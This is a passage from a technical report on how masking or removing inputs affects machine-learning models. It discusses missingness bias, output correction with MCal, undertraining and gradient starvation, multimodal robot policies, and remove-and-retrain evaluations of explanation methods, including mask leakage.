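
| Randomly placed squares, accuracy averaged over all masking levels | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
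|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-50, trained with grey patches | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet, trained with grey patches | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Grey fill is better for networks trained on inputs with grey patches, so an analyst should find out how a network was trained before choosing how to mask its inputs.

A mask's shape can also reveal the answer, as when a hole has the exact outline of a pair of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally, which hides the same area but destroys the outline. A network that doesn't use the outline should do much worse with the original mask, which covers the object, than with the scrambled one, which exposes parts of it. For the ordinary ResNet-50, this gap was widest with layer masking, so the outline helped less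 there than with black or grey fill. The fill colour can also cause errors. With black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Retraining on masked images can make the outline an even stronger clue.

### A number for missingness bias

The usual measure of missingness bias, the shift in how often a model predicts each class, has an exact formula. Let p_c be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and q_c the share of masked inputs. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

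bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c).

Suppose a model classifies half of a set of complete brain scans as healthy and half as tumour. If it classifies 80% of the masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. If it classifies all of them as healthy, the bias is ln 2, or 0.69. If the share of each class is the same for masked and complete scans, the bias is zero. The bias is infinite if the model predicts a class on masked inputs that it never predicted on complete ones, so the test set needs to be large enough to include every class.

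The formula counts some unavoidable information loss as bias, so a positive value does not prove that the model is malfunctioning. If 60% of patients are healthy and the mask hides everything informative, the best possible answer is "healthy" every time, and the bias is still ln(1/0.6) = 0.51.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

The previous section introduced Sridhar and colleagues' correction of raw scores, *Wz* + *b*, as a tool for commercial models. They call it MCal. To fit it, they mask a fixed share of every input, say a quarter, and choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected scores predict the classes the model assigned to the complete inputs. They repeat the fit at other masking rates, for a total of 16 rates for images and 10 for text and tables, including zero. They correct each new masked input with the *W* and *b* fitted at the rate closest to its own.

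With four classes, each correction has only 20 numbers, and fitting one took at most five seconds. The fitting problem has no false minima, so repeated runs reach equally good solutions. But with a thousand classes, a correction has about a million numbers and can overfit. In that case, Sridhar and colleagues suggest making each class's corrected score depend only on that class's original score.

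MCal's advantage over retraining was sometimes large. On one of the tabular datasets, missingness bias fell from about 0.10 to 0.006 with retraining and to 0.00002 with MCal. Brain scans were the exception, with retraining leaving a bias of only 0.0007. But the comparison favours MCal, which had a separate correction for every masking rate, while retraining produced a single model trained on inputs with about half their parts hidden. When Sridhar and colleagues used one correction for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining. Retraining also beat MCal in some cases when the model was trained for longer.

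### Is the bias only superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in the model. If so, the model still extracts the right information from a masked input but converts it into badly adjusted scores.

The low bias figures are weaker support for this than they appear. Adding suitable constants to the class scores can generally produce any desired set of class frequencies, whatever has happened inside the network. The experiments used a vision transformer, a language model and boosted trees, but no convolutional networks, which have the worst known failures. Some of the damage in those networks starts early, at the false edges that layer masking tries to prevent. If the internal features no longer distinguish a dog from a car, adjusting the final scores cannot restore the difference. Sridhar and colleagues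 acknowledge that some kinds of model may be harder to correct.

A second worry is that the correction might conceal a real loss of information, because it aims to reproduce the model's own prediction for the complete input. Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 complete scans, 50 of which show tumours. Masking hides the tumour entirely in 20 of those 50. In the other 30 the tumour remains visible, and the model gives these scans a higher tumour score than the remaining 70, but still too low for it to answer "tumour".

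| Treatment of the masked scans | Called "tumour" | Correct | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |
| MCal's fit | 30 | 80 | 0.08 |
| MCal's fit, plus 20 other scans picked at random | 50 | 71 on average | 0 |

MCal's fit labels the 30 higher-scoring scans "tumour" and assigns the other 70 a tumour probability of 20/70, or 29%. The fit corrects the 30 errors that came from poor adjustment but cannot correct the 20 that came from missing information, because its only input is the masked scores, and those 20 scans have the same scores as the healthy ones. The bias figure, not the correction, conceals this loss, since the figure is lowest for the random guesses in the last row, which are less accurate than MCal's fit.

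The choice of target can still mislead in two ways. If the original model makes mistakes, perhaps because it diagnoses tumours from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the correction learns to reproduce them. The correction can also hide how much the model relied on an input. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, setting one to zero halves the output. A linear correction then doubles the output back to its original value, so the hidden input looks unused even though it contributed half of the original prediction.

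The correction did not harm accuracy in these experiments, but users should still check their own corrected model against the true answers. Any remaining loss of accuracy may come from the missing information or from damage that a linear correction cannot repair, and users would need to retrain the model without the input to find out which.

### Checks to run first

A few cheap tests reveal most replacement problems before anyone interprets a result.

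**One test is to mask regions that should not matter.** Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that the model correctly labels "tumour" until someone masks irrelevant areas. The label then changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out squares in the ordinary ResNet-50's images, accuracy averaged 34% if the most important squares went first, but 18% if the squares were chosen at random. Losing random squares should not hurt more than losing important ones. It probably did because scattered squares look more like a maze. However, "irrelevant" is a human judgement. A model that uses snow to recognise huskies will change its answer when the background disappears because it really does rely on the background.

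**Varying the replacement value** helps separate the model's reliance on an input from the effect of the fill. If the answer changes in the same way with black, grey and sampled fill, the model is more likely to be relying on the removed input, but if it changes with only one of them, the fill is the more likely cause. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found similar instability on medical images and no clear criterion for choosing a reliable value. In its tests, even an explanation that the researchers had limited to the known diseased area did not consistently score among the best.

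A changed ranking can also be noise. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to the mean colour changed the ranking of the explanation methods, and a check on the same 120 images showed that the replacement was responsible. But neither replacement reliably separated the methods, so the results for each replacement should include error bars.

A table of how often the model predicts each class, before and after masking, takes minutes to produce. A surge in crossword predictions suggests that the model is responding to the mask. A shift towards the most common class is harder to interpret, because a good model that has lost real information would shift the same way. Comparing masks that hide the evidence with masks of the same size that leave it visible helps to distinguish these causes. If the shift is just as strong when the evidence is visible, the mask is probably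 causing it.

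## Why a model trained on full inputs fails when one is missing

Suppose a model identifies spoken words from sound and from video of the speaker's lips, and it fails when someone switches off the sound. There are three possible causes:

- **Missing information.** "Pat" and "bat" look the same on the lips, so no model could tell them apart without sound.
- **An unfamiliar input.** The training data contained no silent recordings, so the model's output for one is more or less arbitrary.
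- **Undertraining.** The lips do show which word it is, but the model never learned to read them, because the sound was enough to get the training examples right.

The missing information itself causes the information loss. Unfamiliar inputs and undertraining both add to the mismatch loss, so comparing the four conditions cannot separate their effects. Missingness bias and the choice of replacement value concern unfamiliar inputs. Undertraining needs a different explanation and often a different remedy. For example, if a model never learned to read lips, replacing its missing audio with something more realistic will not give it that skill.

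### Pomerleau's ditch

An early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. As Pomerleau describes in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* (1998), it learned to copy a human driver's steering from camera images. One training road was a poorly defined dirt track with a distinct ditch on its right. The network drove well in the direction it had practised, but when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

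When Pomerleau examined the network's hidden units, he found that its road detectors were weak and that it relied heavily on the ditch. The road detectors were still good enough to keep the vehicle on the road, so the network had learned something from the weaker input. A ditch on the wrong side was also a harsher test than a hidden one, because it gave the network false information about where to steer.

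A second ALVINN problem more closely resembles a missing input. To show the network how to recover from mistakes, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image as if the vehicle were somewhere else on the road. This left blank strips at the edges. He first filled them with a method that smeared the painted road lines sideways, and the length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction. The network learned to steer by the smears, which were absent from real images. With a more realistic fill, the average steering error on 100 real images fell from 3.5 to 2.2 units, on a scale of 30 steering positions.

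### Ten weak inputs and one strong one

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, reproduced the ditch problem in a simulation. Ten independent inputs, x₁ to x₁₀, each follow a standard normal distribution. Their sum *S* determines the probability that the answer is "yes", which is 1/(1 + e^(−S)). These inputs correspond to the road edges, since each provides a little information and together they provide all there is. The eleventh input corresponds to the ditch:

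x_strong = α·S + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.04 and α sets the input's strength. At α = 0 it is pure noise.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples for a range of values of α up to 10, with a penalty on large weights, and averaged the results over 100 random datasets. When the strong input was only weakly informative, accuracy was the same with or without it in testing. As α grew, accuracy without the strong input fell far below accuracy with it. The information loss is zero at every α, because the ten weak inputs determine the probability exactly. A linear model also cannot respond erratically to an unfamiliar combination of inputs, so the failure comes from undertraining.

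The penalty explains much of this. Suppose it is the sum of the squared weights, and the model needs to multiply *S* by some factor *w*. It can give each weak input a weight *a* and the strong input a weight *b*, as long as a + αb = w. Ignoring the noise, the penalty 10a² + b² is smallest when

a = w / (1 + 10α²).

At α = 0.5, each weak input gets 29% of the weight it would need on its own. At α = 1 it gets 9%, and at α = 10 it gets 0.1%.

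Shrinking all ten weights equally would not reduce accuracy, because the weighted sum would keep its sign and the model would give the same answers with less confidence. But weights estimated from 1,000 examples also contain random errors, which do not shrink in proportion. Once these errors are larger than *a*, the model does little better than guessing when the strong input is missing.

Sutton and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into groups, training a separate model on each, and averaging the models. A model that sees only the road edges has to learn from them. If the ditch disappears, the ditch model adds nothing to an average of raw scores, so the road-edge model determines the answer.

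Experiments on two language tasks used conditional random fields, which are probabilistic models for labelling sequences of words, and combined models trained on different inputs. For finding names in news reports, one model received fragments of words and the other received lists of known people, places and companies. Both also received basic inputs such as the word itself. The combined models had an F1 score of 86.61, compared with 85.45 for a single model given every input. For finding noun phrases, the combined models scored 94.77, compared with 94.34 for the single model.

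The combined model has the same form as the single model, and its weights are averages of the separate models' weights. Ordinary training could therefore have found those weights but did not, which is good evidence that the single model was undertrained. But every input was present in these language tests, so they do not measure how much the method helps when an input is missing.

### Why learning stops

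Undertraining can occur without any penalty on the weights. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. Let the correct answer *y* be +1 or −1 and let the model's score be f = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and its gradient for one weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −y · xᵢ · (1 − p),

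where p = 1/(1 + e^(−yf)) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The factor (1 − p) is the same for every input. An untrained model with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.5. Once the strong input has raised *p* to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the weak inputs learn from that example fifty times more slowly, although they have contributed little to the answer.

For instance, let the strong input always equal 5*y* and the weak one always equal *y*, so that either alone is enough to predict *y*. If both weights start at zero, the strong input's weight grows five times as fast as the weak input's, so it stays five times as large. The total, *yf*, is then 5 · 5 + 1 = 26 times the weak input's weight. The model is 99% confident when *yf* reaches 4.6, and by then the weak input's weight is only 0.18. If the model had been trained on the weak input alone, that weight would have been 4.6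 at the same confidence.

Hiding the strong input now lowers confidence in the correct answer to 54%, and a little noise can reverse the answer. Longer training won't fix this in practice, because for the weak input to provide 99% confidence by itself, *yf* would have to reach about 120, where the factor (1 − p) is around 10⁻⁵².

Squared-error loss has a similar property, since its gradient is proportional to the remaining error, and all the inputs share that error too.

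### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

In a deep network, a strong input can also prevent useful internal features from forming. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let z_j be the trained network's response to feature *j*, and let s_i² measure the strength of feature *i* in the training data. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

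dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that strengthening *i* in the data leaves the finished network with a weaker response to *j*. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, using an approximation that holds for very wide networks with two classes.

Its simplest demonstration uses points on a plane, in two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a penalty on the weights did not restore the curved boundary.

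The proposed remedy is to penalise large output scores instead of large weights, which discourages the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone. The test used handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in testing. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a network relying on digit shape could reach at most 75% accuracy.

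| Training | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, coloured digits | Coloured | 23.7% |
| Penalty on scores, coloured digits | Coloured | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, grey digits | Grey | 73.0% |

The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, because both followed the misleading colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, and it had learned enough about shape for shape to outweigh colour. The researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test data, so 68.4% is probably better than a user could expect without knowing how the colours would change.

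**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns over complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form in 2020. Each image in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks ignored the photographs completely. Larger networks, stronger regularisation and combinations of several networks made no difference.

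A network may rely on a simple pattern even when another pattern predicts the answer better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that some networks classified textures from a few coarse patterns, although fine detail was more predictive.

More data can sometimes help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and the errors it leaves. For example, a simple rule might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.5 bits of error per example, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The complex rule saves 0.2 bits per example, so its total is shorter only with more than 5,000 examples. In the paper's experiments, neural networks changed rules in the order the theory predicts. But if the simple rule fits the training data as well as the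 complex one, as the digits did in Shah's experiment, more examples of the same kind will never favour the complex rule.

### Models with several channels

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a network with two information channels comes to depend on whichever it learns from faster and neglects the other. Their networks have one branch per channel. The branches exchange information as they process an example, and each makes its own prediction. To measure how much a branch needs the other channel, the researchers replace the information arriving from it with its training average. If accuracy falls from *A* to *A′*, the conditional utilisation rate is

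u = (A − A′) / A.

In a network that recognised hand gestures, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth camera, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour video. Colour video may add little to depth, so this imbalance doesn't prove that the colour branch was undertrained. Training designed to balance the branches raised the network's accuracy only from 79.81% to 80.22%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

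Another of their experiments gives much clearer evidence. The network received a grey image of a digit and a second image whose colour matched the digit in training but was unreliable in testing. Grey images alone gave 99.14% accuracy, while ordinary joint training gave 45.26%. Whenever one channel was learning much faster, the balanced training switched to steps that replaced some of the information passing between the branches with an average, which sped up learning from the slower channel. Accuracy rose to 91.01%, and the grey branch alone reached 99.16%.

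Networks can make little use of one channel even when both are equally easy to learn from. Wu and colleagues trained networks on two identical copies of each image, and many relied mostly on one copy, which varied from run to run. The even split in the earlier example of identical inputs depended on a penalty on squared weights, and real training does not guarantee it. In a separate experiment that used front and rear views of three-dimensional objects as the two channels, a stronger penalty on the absolute size of the weights made the imbalance worse.

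#### Robots

Undertraining can do harm even when no input is missing. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, trained robot arms either with camera images alone or with camera images plus readings of the gripper's position, angle and opening. The readings are precise and easy to learn from, but they don't show where the objects are. On all eight simulated tasks and all six real ones, robots trained with both inputs did worse than those trained with the camera alone.

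| Training | Average success, eight simulated tasks | Picking from a bin, objects in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 73% | 59% |
| Camera and gripper readings | 63% | 32% |
| Both, with smaller updates from the readings | 81% | 67% |

To see when the second group went wrong, the researchers had a camera-only robot perform an assembly task but replaced ten consecutive actions with those of a robot trained on both inputs. This did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but much more when it had to find its target. The remedy in the last row reduces how much the network learns from the gripper readings at those moments. How the network combines its inputs also matters. On the assembly task, adding the two sets of internal features together instead of placing them side by side gave 95% success without the remedy, compared with 82% for the camera alone.

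Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can neglect the instructions in the same way. *APT* (2026) gives a short proof of why. Let *v* be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action, and let H measure uncertainty. If the image almost determines the instruction, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε.

Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most ε. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, ε is zero and training doesn't push the robot's model to learn any language. *LangForce* (2026) found that one common setup comes close to this. Over 24 simulated tasks, a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model trained with them. The small difference means that these tasks barely test language. A robot would still need instructions in a kitchen where the same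 objects allow several tasks.

Vision is not always the stronger channel. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes an experiment on π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Replacing the model's internal representation of one task's instruction with that of a second task's sent the arm to the second task's object. Developers should therefore measure which channel dominates in their own model.

### When the model did learn the weaker input

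A model that ignores an input may still have learned much about it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied photographs of birds whose background usually matched the type of bird. When the background was removed, networks trained on the complete photographs classified the birds about as well as networks trained on the birds alone. In this report's terms, hiding the background caused almost no mismatch loss.

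The same paper tested networks on pairs of images, one easy to learn from and the other harder. Some of these networks scored 0% on the hardest test group, where the easy image pointed to the wrong class. Yet a simple classifier could identify the harder image's class from the networks' internal features. The information had reached the last layer, which gave it too little weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of examples in which the easy image was an unreliable guide to the class, greatly improved performance on the difficult cases.

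*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with methods designed to prevent reliance on spurious cues. Those methods did better mainly because they weighted features better in the last layer. The features themselves were about as good as those learned by ordinary training.

Retraining the last layer does not always work. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that ordinary training learns the harder features well only if they are much less noisy than the easy ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found some neurons that responded to both the relevant feature and the misleading one, such as a skin lesion and a coloured patch beside it. A new last layer can change the weight given to such a neuron but cannot separate the two signals inside it.

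Even Shah's result with digits and photographs is disputed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks do use the photographs if one keeps only the highest-ranked components of what they have learned. A network may therefore have learned something usable from an input even if that input has no effect on its answers.

### Telling the causes apart

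In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), researchers removed the objects from the view of a robot's wrist camera. Success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for GR00T, another robot model, although a second camera still showed the objects. This test alone does not show why the models failed. The second camera may lack the detail needed for a precise grip, the edited wrist images may have been too unlike the training data, or the models may never have learned to find objects with the second camera. Training a new model without objects in the wrist view would show how much information the second camera provides.

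Comparing training methods can also show that missing information doesn't fully explain a model's errors. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) trained models on video clips with sound and tested them without the sound. Its method scored 34.74% higher than an earlier method also trained on both video and sound, so the missing sound can't account for all of the earlier method's errors.

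Conditional infill replaces the hidden input with a value predicted from the visible ones. In Sutton and colleagues' simulation, replacing the strong input with α·S would restore almost all the accuracy, even though the classifier had barely learned to use the weak inputs, because the infill already combines their information. Such a recovery shows that the visible inputs hold the information, but not that the model can use them directly.

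Retraining only the last layer on masked inputs helps to show whether the network already computes useful features from the inputs that remain. If accuracy recovers, the network had those features but weighted them badly. If accuracy recovers only when the whole network is retrained, either the network never learned the features or the mask damages them. Masking an irrelevant part of the input helps to distinguish these two causes, since a harmful mask should lower accuracy there as well. When a whole channel is missing, there may be no irrelevant part to mask, but replacing the channel with a real, uninformative recording, such as one of a quiet room, instead of zeros serves the same purpose.

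| Test | Result | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask an irrelevant part of the same size | Accuracy falls about as much | Unfamiliar input | Change the replacement value, or train with masks |
| Mask an irrelevant part of the same size | Accuracy hardly changes | Missing information or undertraining | Retrain without the input |
| Conditional infill | Accuracy recovers | Unfamiliar input or undertraining | Use the infill in practice, or retrain the last layer to find the cause |
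| Conditional infill | Accuracy stays low | Missing information, or a poor infill | Retrain without the input |
| Retrain the whole model without the input | Accuracy recovers | Unfamiliar input or undertraining | Use the new model, or retrain only the old one's last layer to find the cause |
| Retrain the whole model without the input | Accuracy stays low | Missing information, or a poor learner | Try a stronger model, then look for another source of the information |
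| Retrain only the last layer on masked inputs | Accuracy recovers | Useful features with too little weight | Keep the new last layer for masked inputs |
| Retrain only the last layer on masked inputs | Accuracy recovers only with full retraining | Features never learned, or damaged by the mask | Balance the training between inputs, or train with masks |

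## Retraining without an input to measure what it carries

The best-known use of retraining without an input is to judge explanation methods, which score every pixel or word for its importance to a model's output. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so Hooker and colleagues proposed an indirect test called remove and retrain (ROAR). It removes the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new model on the altered images. If the scores are right, the new model should have little to learn from.

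### The ROAR procedure

To test one explanation method on one set of photographs:

1. Train a classifier on the complete photographs.
2. Use the explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test photograph, and rank the pixels within each one.
3. In both sets, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean of each colour channel. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
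4. Train five new classifiers from random weights on each copy, and average their accuracy on the matching test photographs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the pixels ranked at random.

The explanation method beats chance if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on the 16-input dataset described earlier, where they knew the correct ranking. The inputs of each example are

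x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the answer is "yes" when *z* is positive. The values *z*, η and ε come from standard normal distributions, while *a* and *d* are lists of 16 weights that stay the same for the whole dataset. Only the first four weights in *a* differ from zero, so the worst possible ranking puts those four inputs last. The quick loss of accuracy without retraining, described earlier, occurred under this ranking and made it look like a good one. Retraining exposed it as bad.

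On real photographs, many popular methods did no better than random ranking.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Against random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | Worse |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a black image to the real one, times the pixel's value | Worse |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values blocked inside the network | Worse |
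| SmoothGrad | The average score over 15 noisy copies of the image | Worse |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | The average squared score over those copies | Much better |
| VarGrad | The variance of the score over those copies | Much better |

The pattern was the same on ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs of birds. The first three methods in the table also failed to beat a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the classifier. Squaring these methods' scores before ranking, without any averaging, made them slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels.

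### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a formal definition of the information that a particular kind of model can extract from an input. Let V be a family of models, such as every network with a given architecture. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss that any member can reach with a blank in place of X. The usable information in X, measured in bits, is

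I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

the best loss without the input minus the best loss with it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of V with encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, intercepted messages hold as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computing power could break the code. For a network that cannot break it, the usable information is close to zero. Usable information equals Shannon's measure if V includes every possible function.

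Usually people want to know what X adds to the inputs they already have. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to this case. With B for the other inputs,

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

This is the information loss, measured in bits, for the best models in the family. Hewitt and colleagues estimate it by training one model on B and X together, and another on B with zeros in place of X. Any constant would work as well as zero, because the second model trains with it.

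Both definitions require two trained models, because the member of V that predicts best with X is generally not the one that predicts best without it. Suppose the answer is "yes" in half the cases, and X is a test that is right 90% of the time. A model trained with X learns to give a probability of 90% to the answer the test indicates, and its average loss is 0.47 bits. A model trained with blanks in place of X learns to give each answer a probability of 50%, and its average loss is 1 bit. X therefore provides the difference, 0.53 bits.

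Suppose someone saves effort by giving blanks to the first model. It never received a blank in training, so it might give "yes" a 99% probability every time. Its average loss would then be 3.33 bits, and X would seem to provide 2.86 bits, although one bit is enough to specify the answer. Of those 2.86 bits, 2.33 are mismatch loss.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applies the definition to text by fine-tuning a language model twice, once on the real texts and once on empty strings, and comparing the two models' losses on held-out examples. The resulting estimate of usable information is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. After ten passes through the training data, accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but the estimate was at its lowest, because the models had begun assigning lower probability to the correct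 answers well before they started getting them wrong.

These definitions involve removing the same input from every example. ROAR instead removes pixels that the explanation method under test chooses separately for each photograph. Much of the criticism of ROAR comes from this difference.

### The retrained model is not the one being explained

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained classifiers, whereas the explanation describes the original classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) gives this as one reason to avoid retraining. Hooker and colleagues argue, however, that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, who use a variant of ROAR in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), add that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers.

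These replies are reasonable but not conclusive. A program that found the main object in each photograph and gave its pixels the highest scores would probably do very well in ROAR without running the classifier.

Cai and colleagues found a more specific reason why correct explanations can do badly on ROAR. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it leaves these in place. Suppose pointed ears are strong evidence for "fox" and weaker evidence for "dog". In photographs of foxes, the ears get high scores and are removed. In photographs of dogs, the ears make "fox" more likely, so they get negative scores and stay. Pointed ears now appear only in the photographs of dogs, and a retrained classifier can use them as a sure sign of a dog.

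Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores removes this clue. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, with 90% of pixels removed, integrated gradients did worse than random with the signed ranking. With the unsigned ranking, it did better than random, since accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal. The results for squared scores in Hooker and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since squaring also discards the sign.

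Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain. An explanation can pass this test by finding pixels that the model uses, even if other parts of the photograph also hold useful information. Integrated gradients came first on this test for all three small datasets, as the researchers had expected from theory. This agreement is only modest support for the new test, because a test of explanations should be able to contradict the theory behind them. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, and found that it hardly distinguished the methods.

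Artificial data can provide the known answers that ROAR lacks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli made images that stack a handwritten digit and a meaningless square patch in random order, with only the digit determining the class. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. They highlighted the patch because the digit was in that position in other images. The gradients of networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs highlighted only the digit.

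### Redundant inputs look unimportant until all are gone

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it". If a model relies entirely on "great", a correct explanation ranks that word first. But a model retrained without "great" can learn the same thing from "liked", so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues address this by testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last redundant input is removed.

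Madsen and colleagues instead recalculate the scores after each round of removal and retraining. Once "great" is gone, the next model has to rely on "liked", so a correct explanation ranks it highly and the next round removes it. They tested this on the 16-input dataset, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recalculation gave exactly the same accuracy curve as the correct ranking, while the ordinary procedure did worse. On long medical texts about diabetes, gradients beat random removal only when they were recalculated.

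Recalculating the scores takes computing time, and after the first round they explain the retrained models, not the original one. Removing a tenth of the words per round can also leave some redundant words behind, but removing one word at a time would require training far too many models.

### The mask can give away the answer

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, which ROAR then paints grey. The grey patch still shows where the object was, so a retrained classifier can get every answer right from the patch alone. Under ROAR, this high accuracy counts against the explanation.

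*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce mask leakage and measures the leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete photographs.

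Their analysis divides up the information that a retrained classifier can draw on. With *C* for the class, *M* for the mask and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what a removal test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask itself, and I(C; M | x′) is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. With a grey fill, this last term is practically zero because the grey pixels already show where the mask is, so it cancels almost none of the information in the mask.

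Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

The new fill made the results much more consistent. Eight explanation methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with the usual fill (a correlation of −0.01), but their correlation was 0.61 with the new one. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new fill also moved SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, whose masks had leaked so much information, from last to first among four related methods.

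Rankings with and without retraining also became similar. When the most important pixels were removed first, their correlation was 0.84 instead of 0.15. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining, cutting the time for one explanation method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. However, neighbouring pixels in these photographs are so alike that averaging may restore much of what a scattered mask removes. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also points out that ROAD works only for images.

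#### A digit encoded in one pixel

Leakage has the opposite effect in tests that keep the chosen inputs and remove the rest, because high accuracy then counts in the explanation's favour. A method called L2X trains a selector network, which chooses the pixels to keep, together with a predictor network, which classifies the image from those pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in which L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy while keeping only one pixel per image.

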